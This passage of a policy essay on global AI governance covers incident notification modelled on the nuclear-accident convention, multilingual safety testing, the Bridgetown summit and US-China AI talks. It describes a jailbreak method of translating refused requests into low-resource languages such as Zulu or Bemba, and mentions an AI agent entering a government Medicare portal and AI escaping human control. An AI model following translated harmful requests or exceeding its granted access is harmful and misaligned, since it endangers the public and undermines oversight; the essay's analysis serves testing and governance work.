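The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause and the likely spread. Each party keeps a contact point that is always available. Under Article 8, the IAEA can also help a party plan radiation monitoring if that party has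 no nuclear activities and borders a nuclear state that has not joined. The drafters recognised that a warning system also has to help states that might otherwise be unable to detect the danger.

An AI version would need one major addition, a duty on each party to make developers on its territory report to it first, within a fixed time. The convention places its duties on governments, but in the Medicare case the American government may have known no more than the Australian one did. Requiring developers to report matters more for AI than for nuclear power because escaped radiation is easy to detect, while an agent that copies some files may leave no sign that anyone notices.

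The OECD has largely worked out what to report. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm counts as a "hazard". The same system can therefore record both a wrongly stopped benefit payment and an escaped agent. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, only seven of them mandatory, so a small agency could file a basic report quickly.

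However, the OECD's public incident monitor relies on news reports, so it could not have recorded the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it in September, and it will probably miss a benefits scandal that only a local radio station covers. The OECD also cannot make a company report anything.

A combined channel could use one form and send different parts of it to different people. When the supplier of the fraud-scoring software discovers that the software has been overestimating the risk for immigrant families, those families need to know that they can appeal. Safety researchers need the technical cause, without claimants' names. Agencies in other countries that bought the same software need a warning and a way to check their own records.

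Pooling reports would help small countries most. If a system has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, a country that uses it 5,000 times has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and one case may look like bad luck. Twenty such countries together would expect about ten cases, enough for someone to look for a pattern.

Victims and researchers want partly different things, though. Victims want to know who is responsible, while researchers want reports of near misses, which companies share more readily if they will not be punished for them. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for near misses. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. AI developers could have similar protection for near misses and a strict duty to tell victims about actual breaches.

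Countries also need teams to receive warnings, and poor countries have few. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Even Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, was slow to notice OpenAI's email. A regional team covering several poor countries would make the warning channel much more useful, and it could also deal with ordinary cyberattacks.

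### One test, two kinds of failure

Testing in local languages may connect the three problems even more closely. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-4 nearly always refused in English. When they tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, at least one version worked for 79 per cent of the requests. Developers have replaced GPT-4 many times since, so the figure is out of date, but allAfrica reported that the weakness remained in November 2026.

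The university department could test for this weakness while checking a model's medical advice. In this invented example, its testers write 500 medical questions and 500 requests that the model should refuse, then give the model all 1,000 in both English and Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia.

| Result | English | Bemba |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to medical questions | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) |
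| Harmful requests that the model fulfils | 5 (1%) | 100 (20%) |

The wrong medical answers mainly endanger patients who speak Bemba, but when the model fails to refuse a harmful request in Bemba, people everywhere are at risk, because a criminal in London can translate a request into Bemba and the answer back into English. The model's safeguards are therefore only as strong as they are in the language where they work worst. This gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for testing in poor ones, which is a more reliable basis for funding than charity.

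The test would also be cheap. If two people each spent five minutes on each of the 2,000 answers, they would need about 333 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $6,700, much less than the department's annual budget. The testers would also learn the skills their government needs to check a welfare agency's software.

The international network of testing institutes has already tried this on a larger scale. Its second joint test covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, but left out most of the world's languages. The network could train local testers and give them a common method, so that failure rates in Bemba and Swahili could be compared.

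Finding a failure does not fix it, because the department cannot retrain a closed model and the developer may see little profit in improving its model's Bemba. Publishing the requests the model failed to refuse at once would show criminals which language to use. It would be better to tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period, since the deadline would put some pressure on the developer to act. Governments could add to this pressure by buying only models that pass tests in the languages their citizens speak.

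### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN tried to bring these goals together at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The agenda included access and linguistic diversity alongside safety but excluded military AI. Xinhua's Chinese service reported that more than 250 people took part. It also quoted Prime Minister Mottley as arguing that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country must be able to understand and regulate AI systems to protect its people.

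At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica lists six elements, and the table shows the money and authority available for each.

| Element of the framework | Problems it could help with | Money or authority behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Harms to people, catastrophic risk | None until states put them into national law |
| Common approaches to testing | All three | Budgets of existing testing institutes |
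| Clear safeguards and standards | Harms to people, catastrophic risk | Existing standards bodies can write them, but not enforce them |
| Basic transparency requirements | Harms to people, catastrophic risk | National laws in some countries |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Mainly catastrophic risk | No international body with power over developers |
| Support so that every country can take part | Mainly equitable access | Existing aid programmes and a UN fund that is still a proposal |

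Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and gave governments a year to develop the framework, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

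The framework would not bind anyone. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it was neither a treaty nor regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, Global Issues reported. A non-binding framework would suit incident reporting and local testing, which mostly need a common method and trained people. It would do little to restrain a frontier developer, because the developer could refuse "independent oversight".

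Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a pool of 1,000 chips would cost about $22 million a year to rent. If 50 countries shared it equally, each would have 20 chips running all year, more than four times what the university department could afford with its whole budget. Five pools would cost about $110 million a year, which a few rich governments could easily pay. But the summit's Call to Action only urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more, and Xinhua mentions no sums.

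President Macron made a more forceful proposal by video, that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a country's market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Call. His proposal reverses the nuclear bargain, because companies rather than states would accept restraint in return for access. Governments already control their markets, so such a rule could have real force if enough large economies adopted it, though allAfrica does not mention any that have.

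The summit also helped connect groups of countries with different priorities. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By then 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the call, up from 20 countries and the Commission in September.

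A year is very little time to reach a UN agreement, and Guterres leaves office just over a month into that year. The 1986 convention shows that states can move faster after a frightening accident if they ask little of one another. A duty to report serious AI incidents, a common form and a list of contact points could plausibly be ready by November 2027, and the Global Dialogue's session in May would be a good time to discuss a draft. Independent oversight of frontier models will take longer, because the governments that host the developers would first have to agree to it.

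## One organisation or many, and can any work without the United States and China?

The framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown would depend on testing institutes, standards bodies, national regulators and aid programmes, none of which has authority over the others. Some scholars would prefer a single world organisation for AI, while others would keep the separate bodies and try to make them work together. Either way, the United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers, and neither country has agreed to let an international body restrain those developers.

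### The case for one body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from how states have governed trade, the environment and other subjects. The best argument for a central body comes from trade. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. An AI organisation with similar authority could influence other international bodies as well as states.

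A central body could also stop agreements from working against each other. From 1987, the ozone agreement encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to settle this conflict with climate policy, and states took almost three decades to agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

A single body would also save small states money. Suppose a country sends two officials to each of eight AI bodies, each body meets three times a year, and each trip costs $5,000 per official. The country spends $240,000 a year on travel. If one body did all the work and met six times a year, the country would spend $60,000. Separate bodies would also no longer have to compete for the same few AI experts.

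### The case for several

The main objection to a central body is that it would take too long to create. Cihon and colleagues compared two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The later talks also covered many more subjects, but talks on a world AI organisation would too.

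Such an organisation would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept most of its targets non-binding so that an American president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States has since left it twice. Agreement on broad principles can also hide large differences between states. Every G20 member accepts fairness as a principle for AI, yet the EU has moved to ban some facial recognition while China has allowed software that identifies people's ethnicity (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024).

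A central body is also an easier target for lobbyists, and its failure could discredit the whole effort. Cihon and colleagues note that a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. They are right, but the surviving bodies may be unable to do the failed one's job. If the chemical weapons inspectorate collapsed, UNESCO could not take over its inspections.

Roberts and colleagues want to strengthen the existing bodies because cooperation can continue in one forum while another is deadlocked. They cite climate policy, where governments turned to cities, companies and smaller agreements after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed. For AI, they suggest that the OECD provide expert analysis and that the G20 give it a mandate, since many countries see the OECD as a European-dominated club. The two organisations already work this way on international tax.

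The tax precedent has since become less encouraging. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large companies. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Good coordination between institutions did not prevent the United States from weakening the agreement.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation because it could block better efforts. Whether one body or several is better also depends on the job. A chip registry should be central, because smuggled chips could go untraced if two registries did not share records. Tests in Bemba and Swahili can have different organisers as long as they use the same method.

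### Forum shopping

When several bodies deal with the same subject, states and companies can go to the one most likely to give them what they want, which is called forum shopping. For example, patents moved from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization. Developing countries had earlier wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with patents in trade, because they had more influence there, but richer countries resisted. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

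The same thing can happen with AI standards. Roberts and colleagues observe that ISO and IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) all write them. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. A company whose proposal is unpopular in one body can try another, and a ministry that adopts the standard may not know that experts elsewhere had objected.

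Forum shopping can also help a good idea get past a deadlock. In 1996 the parties to the convention that now hosts the autonomous weapons talks agreed to only partial limits on landmines. Canada and a group of campaigners started separate negotiations, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. Frustrated campaigners have suggested doing the same for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and in 2025 five European countries decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

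### Mapping the existing bodies

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the world would probably end up with several institutions for AI (a "regime complex") instead of one. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg have since coded more than a hundred such institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, the trio's 2025 paper found that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour is awkward for supporters of a regime complex, because specialisation is supposed to be one of its main benefits.

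Guey and colleagues' own comparison of 15 initiatives in June 2026, which included China's WAICO, looked at what each one stands for. They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and combined five of the scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

For example, a body that fully emphasised sovereignty and development, gave some attention to openness and safety, and ignored rights would score 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = +2. The table groups all 15 bodies by how they admit members.

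| Who can join | Orientation scores |
|---|---|
| States that share certain values | G7 Hiroshima process −1.5; Council of Europe convention −1.5; Global Partnership on AI −1; network of testing institutes −1 |
| States that meet a capability test | OECD principles −1 |
| States in one region | EU AI Act −2; ASEAN guide 0; African Union strategy +1.5 |
| Other clubs | Bletchley summit −1; Seoul summit −0.5; BRICS statement +2 |
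| Any state | UN Dialogue and Panel 0; UNESCO Recommendation +1; China's 2023 AI initiative +1.5; WAICO +2 |

All four bodies that screen members by their values lean towards rights and safety, while none of the four open to any state do. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming around sovereignty and development, with WAICO as its first permanent organisation.

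The striking pattern depends on comparing four cases with four others, two of which are Chinese. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not test whether other people would give the same ones. They took WAICO's priorities from a founding statement but several others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The index adds three themes and subtracts only two, so a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's Recommendation. A positive score therefore does not necessarily mean that a body neglects rights.

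Guey and colleagues made three testable predictions about WAICO's membership, and the agreement that 29 states signed a month later largely bears them out. They expected members to be mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and none of the 29 founders listed by SESEC belongs to the OECD or the G7. They expected no political test for membership, and SESEC reports that WAICO claims to be open to any state. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded by mostly rich democracies that now works through the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, about a tenth of WAICO's founders, belong to both.

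These predictions were fairly easy to make, because there had already been reports about which regions China was inviting. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that countries joined to get technology or to please China and cared little about values tests. Members also don't seem to think they have chosen a side. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of testing institutes, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 before joining WAICO in 2026. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes similar behaviour by South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, side with different powers on different questions and mediate between rival sets of rules.

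WAICO's formal organisation has also developed since the study, which scored it 1 out of 5. The July agreement provides for a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a defined membership, but not a budget. By the same scoring WAICO would now get 4, more than UNESCO's Recommendation, although it has done very little yet.

### What the United States and China want

The Trump administration opposes global rules but not all cooperation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies, and it supported work with like-minded countries instead. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. According to Chatham House, the administration takes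 this position because most leading AI companies are American, so Washington can regulate them at home if it wants to and gains little from letting others do it.

China supports global governance on its own terms. The principles in its 2025 action plan include respect for sovereignty, fairness, safety and controllability, and a focus on development, and Chinese officials describe the UN as the main place to make global rules. However, Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. China and the United States therefore both have reasons to refuse the checks that an agreement on restraint would need.

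The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September, according to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before the second meeting, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

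At the summit, the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The difference in wording may not matter much, but China's description leaves more room to discuss access to technology.

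In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

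China is also tightening control of its own technology. Two ministries have proposed restricting exports of 23 AI-related technologies, and one reason they give is that AI could escape control or spread improperly. This suggests that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, though the restrictions would also protect Chinese companies from foreign competitors.

### What can the others do without them?

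Other countries can do most of what is needed to address harms to people without the United States and China. The European AI treaty can take effect without American or Chinese ratification, and a welfare ministry in Chile or Kenya can test its software whether or not the United States approves. But people in the United States and China get no protection from agreements their governments reject, and foreign regulators will still find it difficult to get records from American and Chinese suppliers.

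Equitable access is possible without one of the two countries but harder without both. The university department can adapt a Chinese open-weight model without American help, as long as it can rent chips. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, the department could buy access from an American company. If neither country took part, it would depend on the rest of the world, which had only about 10 per cent of the computing performance in Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers. That would be enough to adapt small models and test them in local languages, but those models would gradually fall behind. European and other Asian donors could still pay for training and data.

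Reducing catastrophic risk depends far more on the United States and China. If every other country promised not to race towards more dangerous models, the race would hardly change. If only one of the two held back, it would risk giving the other a decisive lead. Roberts and colleagues see an advantage in needing so few parties, because an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Climate negotiators, by comparison, need far more countries to make a difference.

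Other countries can still reduce the damage from a dangerous model. They can secure the data centres on their territory, prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks, and require firms that sell custom-made DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. These measures would help whether the threat came from a terrorist or from an AI system that had escaped human control. But a buyer refused by one DNA company can try another abroad, so even DNA screening would have a large gap if American and Chinese suppliers did not take part.

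### Making market access conditional

Countries without frontier developers still have customers, and can set conditions on sales to them. Macron proposed in Bridgetown that developers should accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a country. Whether a developer complied would depend partly on how much business it stood to lose.

Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, and accepting independent tests would cost it $1 billion a year. If the countries demanding tests provide 3 per cent of its profit, it would lose $600 million by leaving them, so it leaves. Their citizens lose a useful service and nobody is safer. If the countries provide 10 per cent, leaving would cost $2 billion, so the developer accepts the tests. The countries must together provide more than 5 per cent of its profit to succeed, and none will want to go first if it thinks the others may not follow.

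The ozone agreement could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out became more expensive as others joined. An AI agreement could similarly come into force only when its members made up a set share of the market. This would let a coalition grow without exposing its first members to the whole cost.

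A coalition could also divide its demands into separate agreements. Cihon and colleagues discuss this "critical mass" approach for military AI, under which a powerful state might accept rules on testing but refuse limits on use. The United States might join a scheme for reporting incidents but reject inspections. The Call for Control gained 12 countries in two months, but its supporters would need to agree on a specific rule before their number could affect a developer's decision.

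Experience with EU law suggests that market access gives enough leverage to secure modest demands. Chatham House argues that the "Brussels Effect" has not yet appeared in AI, because countries that might have copied EU rules are turning to investment or to deals with the United States and China. Yet most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, evidently because they value the European market enough to accept some paperwork.

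A demand to slow down would be very different. If the developer in the example believed that delay could lose it a lead worth $50 billion, even losing its entire yearly profit would not persuade it to stop. Customers also have little power over the maker of an open-weight model, because people can download it without buying anything. The United States may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large coalition could withstand such threats better than one small country, but few governments will risk losing chips over a pledge that most developers already claim to follow.

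### A narrow agreement between the two

The two powers could instead start with a few measures that benefit both. The incident channel is a sensible choice because neither has to reveal model weights or slow its developers. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could help the company stop it and make the Chinese government less likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

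Who takes part in talks between the US and China will matter. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the May 2024 talks in Geneva as a mismatch, since the American team was made up of technical experts and the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Linking the new dialogue to trade talks gives it the attention of powerful ministers, but they may know little about testing models. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt warnings about AI. The two governments should give the dialogue its own technical staff and keep it going when other talks fail, as Washington and Moscow kept their hotline through the worst years of the Cold War.

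Leaving chip controls out of a first agreement makes it easier to reach but leaves one of China's main complaints unaddressed. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation. An agreement on restraint would probably have to deal with those controls, because inspectors would count chips and chips are what China most wants to buy.

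A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. It would not have helped Australia when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The two governments could publish the form they use and the kinds of incident that trigger a warning, so that other countries could adopt the same system. They would not have to share the warnings themselves, some of which would contain secrets.

### Does a crisis have to come first?

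Chatham House doubts that any of these efforts will lead to strong global rules under present conditions. It argues that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become clearly worse than cooperating. Until then, the United States and China have reasons to race, other countries want access more than regulation, and companies have far more money and expertise than the officials who would supervise them.

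History partly supports this argument. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow eight months later, and Chernobyl quickly led to the convention on nuclear accidents. But a crisis does not guarantee a good agreement. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread, and by then the United States had left the negotiations.

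The American and Chinese talks suggest that modest cooperation can begin without a disaster. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026, before that summer's incidents, and by July officials were planning the September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The incidents may have made an alert channel more attractive, but the two governments did not need a fatal disaster to start talking. This is only weak evidence against Chatham House's argument, which concerns a durable system of governance rather than an alert channel.

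Waiting for a crisis would also be dangerous. Suppose that each year has a 20 per cent chance of a frightening accident that does little damage, and a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would then come first about one time in eleven. Nobody knows the real figures, but the possibility that a catastrophe comes first is reason enough to try for an agreement now.

Governments can also prepare for a crisis without relying on one. When the banking system nearly collapsed in 2008, they already had the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of finance officials founded in 1999. Within seven months of the failure of Lehman Brothers, G20 leaders had given it more members and a stronger mandate as the Financial Stability Board. For AI, testing institutes could agree now on how to examine a model after an accident, and lawyers could draft an agreement that lets inspectors into data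 centres. The American and Chinese governments might refuse to sign it today, but they would have a draft to work from if a frightening accident changed their minds.
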